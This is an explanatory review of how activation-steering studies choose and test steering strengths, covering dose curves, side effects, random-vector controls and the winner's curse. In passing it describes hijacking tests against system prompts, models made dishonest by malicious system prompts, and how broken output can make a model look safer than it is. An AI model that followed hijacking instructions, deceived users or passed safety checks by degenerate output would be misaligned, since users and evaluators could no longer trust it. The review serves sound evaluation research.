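Pharmacologists have a similar problem with drugs, and they usually fit a curve to a range of doses. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this approach to steering. It tests whether a strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, using tools and reading their results over several turns. Some of the steering vectors increase refusal and others reduce it. Each experiment used 200 requests in both settings.

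Pinto's earlier work had summarised the transfer with a gain, measured at one strength:

T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

A value above 1 means the agent setting amplifies steering, and a value below 1 means it weakens it. The new study instead fits an S-shaped curve with four parameters: a starting level, a final level, a steepness and a midpoint. The midpoint, known in pharmacology as the EC50, is the dose that brings the response halfway from the starting level to the final level. Comparing the midpoints shows whether the agent needs a larger or smaller dose than chat for the same fraction of the effect.

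| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | T across the doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 3.9 to 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 2.6 to 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 10.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 2.0 to 0.9 |

In every row T crosses 1, so the agent setting "amplifies" steering at one dose and "weakens" it at another. Shifting the toy curve produces most of this pattern. If the agent's midpoint were 2 instead of 3, steering at α = 1 would have more than six times the effect it has in chat, but at α = 5 the two effects would be almost equal. A shift alone could not take T below 1, but Pinto's curves differ by more than a shift, and the two settings can also differ in how much refusal there is to remove.

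The same value of T can even correspond to opposite changes. When steered towards refusal, Llama at a dose of 9 and Qwen2.5 7B at a dose of 53 have similar gains, 1.00 and 1.04, but Llama needs a larger dose in the agent setting and Qwen needs a smaller one.

Pinto fits a curve only if the grid has at least five doses, the largest is at least four times the smallest, and the midpoint lies between them, in both settings. A curve with four free parameters can pass through almost any four points, so testing the fit takes at least five. If the grid ends below the midpoint, the level where the curve flattens is a guess. For example, a curve that levels off at 0.20 and has its midpoint at 1.9 fits the first three points of the toy effect curve almost as well as that curve does.

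Pinto then applied the rule to the data from the earlier project. Of the 25 combinations of model, aim and layer that had a grid in both settings, one passed. Of the rest, Llama 3.1 8B with a vector that reduces refusal came closest, falling one dose short in the agent setting. Its response rate was 0.72 at a dose of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32, so the whole change happened between 4 and 8, where there was no data. Testing a dose of 64 as well would have satisfied the rule without adding any information about the midpoint, so the doses also need to be close together where the behaviour changes. For the new sweeps, Pinto first found that region with a pilot in chat, which took little compute.

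The rule is designed to locate a midpoint. A grid of strengths can satisfy it and still stop before the model breaks, so a researcher who wants to find the usable range also needs to test at least one strength at which side effects exceed the stated limit.

Going that far can also distort the fitted curve, because few outputs may stay coherent at high doses. Pinto excluded one result where this happened. When OLMo 2 7B was steered towards more refusal, the fitted midpoint rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent setting, the largest increase in the study. But only coherent outputs counted towards the response. At a dose of 30, 23% of the agent's outputs were coherent, and the measured effect among them was 0.995. At 43, only 2 of 200 were coherent, and the effect was about zero. The program fitted a falling curve to this drop, with a midpoint at a dose that nobody had tested.

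A coding choice made the problem worse. The program could not estimate the uncertainty of the point at 43, so it assigned the smallest uncertainty allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight. The fitted curve gave a shift of +20.4, while the point where the observed responses first crossed the halfway level gave −3.6. Pinto accepts neither number, because a check set up beforehand had flagged that the steering vector no longer separated the two settings better than random vectors did. The researcher should include the collapse in the published sweep but not fit the behavioural curve through it.

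The study is small. It tests one behaviour in eight combinations of model and aim across six models. It has one author, and an autonomous AI system ran the experiments. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply, so tools and turns may not explain the whole shift. Only Llama clearly needed a larger dose as an agent, and its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule about which doses to fit. The evidence that T depends on dose is stronger, because T changed significantly with dose in four of the five combinations in the table.

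### A narrow range that passed its check

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) report contrary evidence in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models on 40 datasets of two-option questions, using only seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier, they took the score of the option that shows the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and used its slope as their measure of steerability. To check whether the choice of multipliers mattered, they recalculated the slopes with different ranges, and the overall trends stayed "highly consistent".

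This is good evidence for Tan and colleagues' conclusions about how steerability varies between behaviours and between inputs. Pinto, whose argument might seem to undermine those conclusions, explicitly declines to call them an artefact of the range. Even with the narrow grid, Tan and colleagues found that steering moved almost half the inputs in the wrong direction for several datasets. They examined inputs separately, and could have missed this with a wider grid if they had looked only at averages.

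The check says much less about damage. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the difference between two tokens' scores changes by the same amount for each unit of α:

y_α(A) − y_α(B) = y_0(A) − y_0(B) + α(M(A) − M(B))

This line has the same slope over any range of strengths, even where the four-word example produces "furious" 94% of the time. A model can therefore collapse while the slope stays consistent. In a real transformer, normalisation eventually bends the line, but you still can't tell from the slope whether the model writes sensible text.

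Two-option questions can miss that steering is too strong, because "A" and "B" still get scores even if the model would no longer write a usable answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they ultimately care about open-ended text, but they rely on earlier findings that the two kinds of test generally agree. Those findings support using two-option questions at moderate strengths but don't show at what strength the agreement ends. A slope also stays the same when a straight line shifts sideways, so it misses the kind of change that Pinto's midpoints measure.

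### Whether the usable range narrows in larger models

Most of these sweeps used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. If the usable range of strengths shrinks as models grow, a grid that works on small models could miss it in large ones. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal 2026 test, looked for such shrinkage in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the experiment, which was run using Claude, the models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), while a vector made from "owl" minus "hawk" pushed them towards "owl". At each strength, the test recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how much the model's score fell on five simple Python problems.

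Larger models had a smaller gap between the steering strength that produced the false answer and the strength that made them incoherent. The largest models became incoherent before they said "owl". Two other questions, tested on the three smaller models, showed a similar pattern.

The result is suggestive, but the test can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how well it knows the fact. Larger models may store the fact more redundantly, which would make it harder to steer them into a false answer but not harder to steer their tone or refusals. The author thinks false facts are probably an unusually difficult target and puts more weight on the differences between models than on the outright failures. Five coding problems are also a coarse measure of damage. In the comments, readers objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering and suggested steering more layers.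 One reader, using a different method, reported no clear barrier up to 12 billion parameters.

Other studies of model size disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that the peak effect of refusal steering shrank as models grew. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), coherence fell much faster in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 70-billion-parameter one.

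*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes one way model size could matter. Llama 3.3 70B returned to the task partway through an answer, while steering was still active, in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. The 70B model's rate is too low to eliminate the usable range of steering strengths by itself.

If steering has to be stronger in larger models both to have an effect and to cause damage, both edges of the usable range move up and the range may not narrow. A fixed grid of strengths would then show a weaker effect and less damage in the larger model, even if the range were just as wide. Testing whether the range narrows in larger models therefore requires sweeps that reach both edges in every model, with strengths in relative units such as η.

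## Measuring what breaks at each strength

A sweep can reach both edges of the usable range and still mislead if researchers measure only the target effect. Many safety tests check that a model doesn't produce something bad, so a model that writes gibberish will usually pass.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* with V-Steer, a method meant to make a model follow the developer's system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. As a model reads a prompt, each attention head stores a "value" vector for every token, holding the information that the head can later copy from that token. V-Steer has two strengths, a boost γ₊ and a suppression γ₋. It multiplies the stored values for the system's instruction by 1 + γ₊ and those for the conflicting user instruction by 1 − γ₋. It edits only the heads through which the user's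 instruction contributes more to the first output token than the system's instruction does. With the default boost of 2.5 and suppression of 0.75, compliance with the system prompt on one set of conflicts rose from under 18% to between 70% and 92%.

Zeng and colleagues then swept both strengths on Llama 3.1 8B, using 30 samples for each task in IHEval, a broader benchmark. They describe boosts from 0.5 to 3.0 in the text, but their results table covers 1.5 to 4.0. The scores below, in percent, are for a suppression of 1.0, which sets the conflicting tokens' values to zero in the selected heads.

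| Boost γ₊ | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting hijacking | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Classification task | 95.0 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
| Information-extraction task | 46.3 | 37.8 | 29.8 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| Text-generation task | 35.5 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Average of all nine scores | 42.0 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 38.7 |

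The average moves by less than three points between boosts of 1.5 and 3.5 only because the safety scores rise while the task scores fall. Over that range, resistance to hijacking rises by 57 points and classification falls by 42. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the flat average that the method doesn't need careful tuning, despite these large changes in the individual scores.

In one of the hijacking tests, the system prompt forbids the phrase "Access Granted" and the user tells the model to begin its answer with that phrase. Broken text passes this test as long as it doesn't contain the phrase. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high scores at very large boosts to attacks failing because the output has degenerated, not because the model follows the system prompt. They warn against choosing strengths by the average alone. Choosing that way from the rows above would give a boost of 3.0, where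 classification has already lost 15 points.

The sweep's results don't include how much of the output was broken at each boost, so it is unclear where the genuine improvement ends. The rule-following scores stay high for most of the range, but they don't show where the improvement ends either, because some of the rules are prohibitions, such as a ban on commas, that broken text can also satisfy.

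### Why a broken model can look safe

Suppose that 70% of a model's coherent answers give in to an attack. Steering doesn't change that percentage, but it turns a fraction b of all outputs into gibberish, which the test counts as safe. The safety score is then

score = 1 − 0.7(1 − b)

The score is 0.30 when no outputs are broken (b = 0) and 0.86 when 80% are (b = 0.8). A method with no protective effect could therefore produce almost the same rise as the one in the hijacking row. The hijacking score can't rule out that 80% of V-Steer's outputs were broken, though it doesn't show that they were.

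Counting coherent and safe, coherent and unsafe, and broken outputs separately solves most of the problem. In the example, the share of all outputs that are coherent and safe falls from 0.30 to 0.06, but the safe share among coherent outputs stays at 0.30, which correctly shows that steering gave no protection. This second share is unreliable when few coherent outputs remain, as in Pinto's experiment.

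Broken output is less likely to pass as an improvement when a test requires the model to produce specific content. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested honesty by giving the model a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. A judge model is told what happened and gives high scores only to answers that disclose the mistake, so omitting it counts as dishonest. However, non-committal answers receive 45 to 59 points out of 100, while the unsteered model, instructed to deceive, averaged 24. If the judge treated gibberish as non-committal, a model that produced it would appear more honest than the unsteered model, but it could not reach the steered models' scores of 62 to 77.

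### Coherence, task completion and harmless requests

The simplest check for broken text is a repetition counter. Zeng and colleagues count an output as collapsed if some five-word sequence occurs more than twice in it. With the default strengths, 0.02% of V-Steer's outputs collapsed. Editing every head instead of only the selected ones raised compliance by 0.4 to 1.4 points in all four test conditions, but it also raised the collapse rate to 0.29%. A researcher who measured only compliance would have chosen the version that collapses more often. Both rates are low, but the counter misses nonsense that isn't repetitive.

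Many researchers therefore ask another language model to rate coherence. Herbster and colleagues used these ratings to choose an operating point. They took the setting with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept coherence to at least 90% of the model's level with a well-behaved system prompt. Their experiment shows that a setting can pass this check and still damage the model substantially.

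They used malicious system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo this by steering. They compared three methods at every layer:

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token. A coefficient of 1 equals the average gap between good and bad responses along the steering direction, and the grid was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- Target steering leaves a token alone if a classifier puts it on the good side of a boundary. Otherwise it moves the token to a chosen point, α standard deviations beyond the average good response. The grid ran from 0 to 36 in steps of 6.
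- Mirror steering uses the same boundary but pushes each token in proportion to its distance from it. A coefficient of 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the other side, and the grid ran from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5.

The settings chosen for steering across all tokens were as follows. Trait scores measure honesty or compassion, and all scores are out of 100.

| Setting | Strength | Trait score | Coherence |
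|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, good prompt, no steering | – | 93 | 95 |
| Honesty, malicious prompt, no steering | – | 24 | 94 |
| Honesty, fixed steering | 4 | 75 | 89 |
| Honesty, target steering | 36 | 77 | 87 |
| Honesty, mirror steering | 4 | 62 | 89 |
| Compassion, good prompt, no steering | – | 81 | 94 |
| Compassion, malicious prompt, no steering | – | 25 | 88 |
| Compassion, fixed steering | 2 | 78 | 87 |
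| Compassion, target steering | 24 | 75 | 91 |
| Compassion, mirror steering | 3 | 71 | 95 |

All six steered settings passed the coherence rule, but at these settings fixed steering lowered performance on all three capability benchmarks: general knowledge, multi-turn conversation and open-ended instructions. At higher coefficients, performance collapsed. Fluent text can contain wrong answers, and a judge that scores fluency, structure and grammar won't necessarily detect them.

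Target steering did almost no harm when it steered towards compassion, but it reduced Llama's capability when it steered towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues traced this loss to the boundary between honest and dishonest text. Ordinary text, such as a general-knowledge question, fell near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the method steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. A method meant to intervene only when needed can still do harm on harmless requests if it misclassifies them, so researchers have to test how it classifies them.

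Over conversations of five or ten turns, fixed steering also made the model reuse its own sentences and phrases more than the other two methods did. Scoring the coherence of one answer at a time can't detect this, because each answer may read well alone. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, so Herbster and colleagues plotted the unsteered rate alongside the steered ones. Fixed steering for compassion lengthened single answers too, from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above.

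For honesty, the strengths chosen for target and mirror steering are the largest in their grids. Coherence was still above the minimum at those strengths, so the sweep doesn't show where the usable range ends for either method, or whether a higher strength would have done better.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion by asking steered models to answer 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and explain their reasoning. If a model failed to give an answer in the required format, the question was marked wrong. Broken output therefore lowered the score, whereas it raised the score in V-Steer's hijacking test.

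One study tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool finds features in the model's activations that distinguish examples with the behaviour from examples without it. It then sets those features to new values. The study compared the tool with asking for the style in the prompt, across 14 styles from humorous to diplomatic, and scored behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

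| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. Averages over the 14 styles understate the worst cases. Steering the 8B model to be humorous reduced its accuracy to 32%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Steering towards professional and analytical styles did less damage because the models already sounded that way when answering exam questions, so steering changed little.

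The same floor limits what we can learn from accuracy. The least coherent responses were still right 30% to 35% of the time, so multiple-choice accuracy never gets close to zero, even when the text is unreadable. Coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 across individual responses, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength. They note that a lower strength might preserve accuracy while still changing behaviour, and that the default may suit one Llama model better than the other. The experiment is good evidence of what users get by default, but not that feature steering always reduces accuracy this much. An earlier Anthropic study, from 2024, steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Sprejer and colleagues, steering had unpredictable off-target effects in that study,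 and extreme strengths reduced coherence.

In one of two checks on harmless requests, Zeng and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks, which contain no conflicting instructions, using a simpler version of V-Steer that boosts the whole system prompt and suppresses the whole user message. At the default strengths, this lowered MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. Reducing the suppression from 0.75 to 0.25 brought MMLU back up to 64.2%, but lowered compliance in one conflict test from 82.9% to 60.6%. Setting the suppression to zero lowered compliance further, to 42.5%, without improving MMLU. Testing three settings was enough to show that most of the MMLU loss comes from suppression above 0.25, and that zero has no advantage over 0.25 on these two measures.

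In the other check, the user's message agreed with the system prompt, so a perfect method would have changed nothing. The two safety scores fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points, but the average over all tasks fell by only 2.0, which again hid most of the loss in safety. The method therefore reduced safety in this check, even though it improves safety when instructions conflict.

### Side effects of 23 methods along the sweep

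Yang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of side effects, using their evaluation suite, SteerScope. They tested 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Most change activations. Some of these use simple averages or existing features, others train the intervention, and two use a separate network that generates the intervention from a description. Four baselines, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, leave activations alone.

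The target was to make a model mention a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, with 500 concepts in all. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Of the 15 metrics, this is the only one for the target effect. Eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the instruction;
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions;
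- truthfulness and two measures of social bias;
- the success rate of harmful requests and the refusal rate for harmless ones.

The other three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

For each side-effect metric, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reverse the sign if lower scores are better, and divide by the length of the metric's scale. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven results, so a composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their scales.

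Yang and colleagues tested most adjustable methods at 14 strengths. They plotted the composite against concept expression for each method, which gives a curve instead of a single point. Side effects generally grew with the target effect. Methods that learn their intervention by training tended to have better curves than those that compute a direction from averages.

On both models, every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. One such method, A-PSR, is trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. At its selected strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A user who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give may still accept the larger side effect.

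The language tests include a closer comparison of prompting and A-PSR. On English instructions for 50 concepts, prompting raised the smaller model's concept expression by 0.96 and reduced relevance by 0.11 on a 2-point scale. A-PSR raised expression by 1.31 and reduced relevance by 0.48.

Some loss of relevance comes from the target, because the prompt that Yang and colleagues used to generate steering instructions asks for mentions of the concept even where they don't fit the question. A target such as honesty needn't conflict with the user's request. Prompting is also a less natural alternative to steering when the prompt causes the problem, as in the honesty experiment, where a malicious system prompt instructed the model to deceive. The result is therefore strong evidence about adding a topic to an answer but weaker evidence about safety.

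The main figure ends each curve at the strength where concept expression peaks and omits methods whose peak is below 0.2. This makes sense for comparing methods, because nobody would choose a higher strength that has less effect and does more harm. But a user also needs to know what happens just beyond the peak, since the same coefficient can act more strongly on another kind of input. Yang and colleagues plot the complete sweeps for every metric in an appendix.

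Measuring only the target effect can make a strength seem to transfer well to new languages when it does more damage there. Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and repeated the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the smaller model's simplest vector, a difference of averages, the gain in concept expression hardly changed, from 0.314 in English to 0.309 in the other languages, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance suffered more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect, and fluency for 9 of them.

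#### What the composite can hide

A composite score for side effects depends on how its metrics are weighted. If one of eleven equally weighted metrics fell from perfect to zero and the others didn't change, the composite would be only 0.09, less than A-PSR's. Yang and colleagues tested their equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. They counted how often prompting remained undominated, meaning no other method had both a stronger target effect and a lower composite at any strength.

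| Weights | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The conclusion is therefore robust for users who care about most of the metrics. For users who care about only one or two, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that another method beats prompting. Yang and colleagues also found that methods rank differently on different metrics, so these users should look at the separate curves.

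Changing the weights doesn't test the metrics themselves, and two of them share the weakness of V-Steer's hijacking test. Gibberish is usually neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, so as a model breaks, the success rate of harmful requests and the refusal rate for harmless ones could both fall, which would improve the composite score. Fluency and relevance also fall, so the composite should still get worse overall, but it may understate the damage at high strengths. On the larger model, rankings by needless refusal had weak or negative correlations with rankings by most other metrics. Broken output would produce that pattern, but there are other possible causes.

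Yang and colleagues also use a score from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, that broken text can't improve. It is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. But it covers only those three, and A-PSR beats prompting on it even though A-PSR has a larger composite.

At low strengths, some methods slightly improved MMLU scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering vectors on the smaller model, some of these gains disappeared or became losses. If steering had merely added beneficial noise, the reversed vectors should have helped too. The result fits a possibility left open by the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, that a real model's loss has a nonzero slope at zero steering.

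### Controls for an equally large push

Even when an intervention has a clear target effect and the model stays coherent, the experiment needs a control for the strength of the intervention. Herbster and colleagues, for example, steered the impostors in a social deduction game towards honesty. The impostors have to lie to win, and the other side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steering. Honest impostors would lose more often, but so would impostors too confused to lie well. Steering them equally hard in an unrelated direction would help separate the two explanations.

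A control can also be a different choice of heads instead of a different vector. Zeng and colleagues applied V-Steer's edits only to the heads the method had not selected. Compliance stayed between 5% and 16%, close to the unsteered 7% to 11%, while the collapse rate was 0.38%, the highest of any version. Editing a random half of the heads gave compliance of 59% to 69%, well below the method's own 79% to 86%, and a collapse rate of 0.35%. The choice of heads therefore matters, and damage alone doesn't produce compliance on this benchmark.

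For steering vectors, Raj matched random controls by their effect on next-token probabilities, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model unequally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the reason in a formula. They measure the disturbance κ as the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral prompts. For a small push of size c along a direction v of length one,

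κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, moving half as far in the first direction disturbs the predictions by the same amount. For each vector, Luo and colleagues searched for the c that brought κ to between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts, so the behaviour they wanted to measure couldn't influence the search.

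The real vector came from the same method that Panickssery and colleagues used, an average difference between paired examples. It was meant to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic, and they tested it on 128 questions. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Random directions share only their size with the real vector.
- Random directions within the eight main axes along which the model's activations vary test whether any push along a busy direction would do.
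- Shuffled-label vectors use the same examples as the real one, but for each pair a coin toss decides which example counts as sycophantic.

The real vector changed the score by 4.23 on average.

| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors with a larger effect than the real one | Cosine with the real vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main axes of activation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
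| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

One in twenty of the 320 random directions had at least 55% of the real vector's effect, so an equally large push can change behaviour considerably even when its direction is unrelated to the concept. The real vector had a larger effect than all the random directions and all the vectors from the main axes, but it failed the shuffled-label comparison at the strict significance level that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance.

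Luo and colleagues reconstructed the shuffled vectors and found that many of them pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, which would explain that failure even if the labels matter. All four shuffled vectors that had a larger effect than the real one had a cosine with it between 0.80 and 0.93. Among the shuffled vectors, the rank correlation between this cosine and the effect was 0.94.

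Shuffling the labels can preserve a direction. Suppose the difference within each pair has a part of length 3 along a direction that all pairs share and a part of length 4 that is unrelated from pair to pair. Averaging with the correct labels adds up the shared parts, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel. With random labels, both parts partly cancel, and both shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows. Their ratio stays at about 3 to 4, so even with many pairs, a typical shuffled vector still has a substantial component along the shared direction, forwards or backwards.

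Before rescaling, the shuffled vector is short and would have little effect at the same coefficient. Rescaling it to match the output change lengthens it, which restores the strength of any part of the real direction it still contains. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines with a ratio they call A, the typical length of the shared part divided by the typical length of the whole difference. A is 3/5 in the example. In the real data it was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Simulated spreads were at least 0.44 across 21 combinations of data, model and layer, all from related Qwen models.

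The two kinds of control test different things. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to the real vector, so outperforming them shows that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general, but not that the vector captures sycophancy rather than something related to it. Shuffled labels test whether it matters which examples get which labels, but they can't distinguish the real vector from close copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the control vectors and the real one, which requires no more model runs.

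The number of control vectors also limits how small the p-value can be. If none of 320 controls has a larger effect than the tested vector, the p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003. Correcting for three kinds of control triples it to 0.009, just below the threshold of 0.01. Luo and colleagues first used 100 controls of each kind, too few for any vector to pass. A paper that compares its vector with five random ones can't get a p-value below 1/6.

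Luo and colleagues also required the vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst. It failed this test against all three kinds of control. On at least seven of the 128 questions, steering moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, which the average of 4.23 doesn't show. They don't know how often their test would detect a good vector, so they treat the failure as inconclusive. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the full set of tests in both Qwen3 14B and a DeepSeek model, though neither result held under slightly weaker statistical assumptions.

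All of these comparisons used one level of disturbance, about 0.1. A vector that stands out from random ones at that level may not stand out at a higher level, where every direction begins to damage the model. Testing this would require matched controls at several strengths, with broken outputs counted separately for the real vector and the controls.

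## Choosing one strength and testing it on fresh data

After a sweep has measured the target effect and the side effects, researchers have to choose a strength. If they choose the one with the highest score, it will usually score lower on new prompts, because this method favours strengths that scored well partly by chance.

### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

Suppose a researcher tests nine strengths, and the method succeeds on exactly half of all possible prompts at every one of them. Each strength gets its own 100 prompts. The standard error of each score, which is its typical distance from the true 50%, is

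√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The largest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.49 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 57%, which is 7 points too high. On 100 new prompts, the winning strength has an expected score of 50%, like all the others.

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of prompts. With 100 combinations of layer and strength, the best combination would score 12 or 13 points too high on average. Using 400 prompts per setting instead of 100 would halve the bias.

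Researchers usually run every strength on the same prompts, which also makes the bias smaller. If the sample happens to contain easy prompts, all nine scores rise together, and this shared luck can't decide which strength wins. If the errors at any two strengths have a correlation of ρ, the bias in points is

1.49 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

or about 3.7 when ρ is 0.75. The shared luck still makes all the scores too high or too low, so a test on fresh prompts remains useful. The bias is also small when one strength is much better than the rest, because luck then rarely changes the winner.

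This bias is an example of the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines it in language model leaderboards, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) in adaptive benchmarking, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) in systems that repeatedly select their own improvements.

The sweep in *Genesis Steering* is about as noisy as the example. Vector A's success rates at strengths −8 and −10 differ by only 2 points, and each has a standard error of about 4 points. A researcher who chose −10 for its higher success rate would be reacting to noise and accepting far more broken outputs.

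### Three rules for picking a strength

Three papers test their chosen strengths on fresh data but choose them differently. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) chooses a strength using a score that combines the target effect with two measures of text quality. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the target effect alone and checks for damage afterwards. Raj looks for the largest target effect within a limit on capability loss.

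| Paper | Criterion for picking | One strength for each | Tests on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Highest combined score | Method, layer and concept | Combined score on other instructions |
| Ding and colleagues | Highest target effect | Method and model | Target effect, capability, changed prompts |
| Raj | Highest target effect within a capability limit | Model, behaviour, direction and limit | Target effect and protected capabilities, then other tests |

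### Picking by a combined score

The task in AxBench, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, is to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept expression (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F), and the harmonic mean combines them:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while text that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction gets 0.

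Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For every concept, they generated answers to ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. They picked the strength with the best score on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. They call each of the 14 settings a factor, and multiply it by the concept's largest activation in a separate dataset to get the actual strength.

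The test answers weren't used to choose the strength, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the reported averages. The choice is still noisy, though. A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and vectors made from a difference of averages scored 0.24 on average, so at least three quarters of their test answers scored 0. With five answers at each strength, one lucky answer can decide which strength is chosen. The choice will often miss the best strength, so the reported average may underestimate what the method could do with more tuning data.

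Prompting averaged 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training. Prompting's lead is more convincing because steering had the advantage of a separate strength for every concept, while prompting had no strength to tune.

Wu and colleagues also plot the scores at each factor. For every method, relevance fell as the factor rose. Concept expression rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but rose more or less throughout at the later layers. With clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value instead of adding to it, both small and large values raised concept expression and reduced relevance, so the smallest value on a grid is not always the weakest intervention.

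The usable range of strengths can be narrow. In one published example, ReFT-r1 was supposed to add positive feelings to an explanation of natural selection. At a factor of 0.2, the judge found no trace of the concept. At 1.0, the answer combined the two subjects, and at 1.2, the model wrote about picnics and laughter instead of natural selection.

The reported averages come from tuning the strength for each concept, so they don't apply to any single strength. Someone who used one strength for all concepts would probably get worse results. The combined score also doesn't show whether a method lost points on the concept, relevance or fluency, although the appendix gives the three scores separately.

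Tuning and testing aren't fully separate either, because Wu and colleagues chose learning rates and other training settings on ten concepts that overlap with the 500. They based most of these choices on how well a method detected concepts, so the overlap probably has little effect on the steering scores.

### Picking by target effect alone

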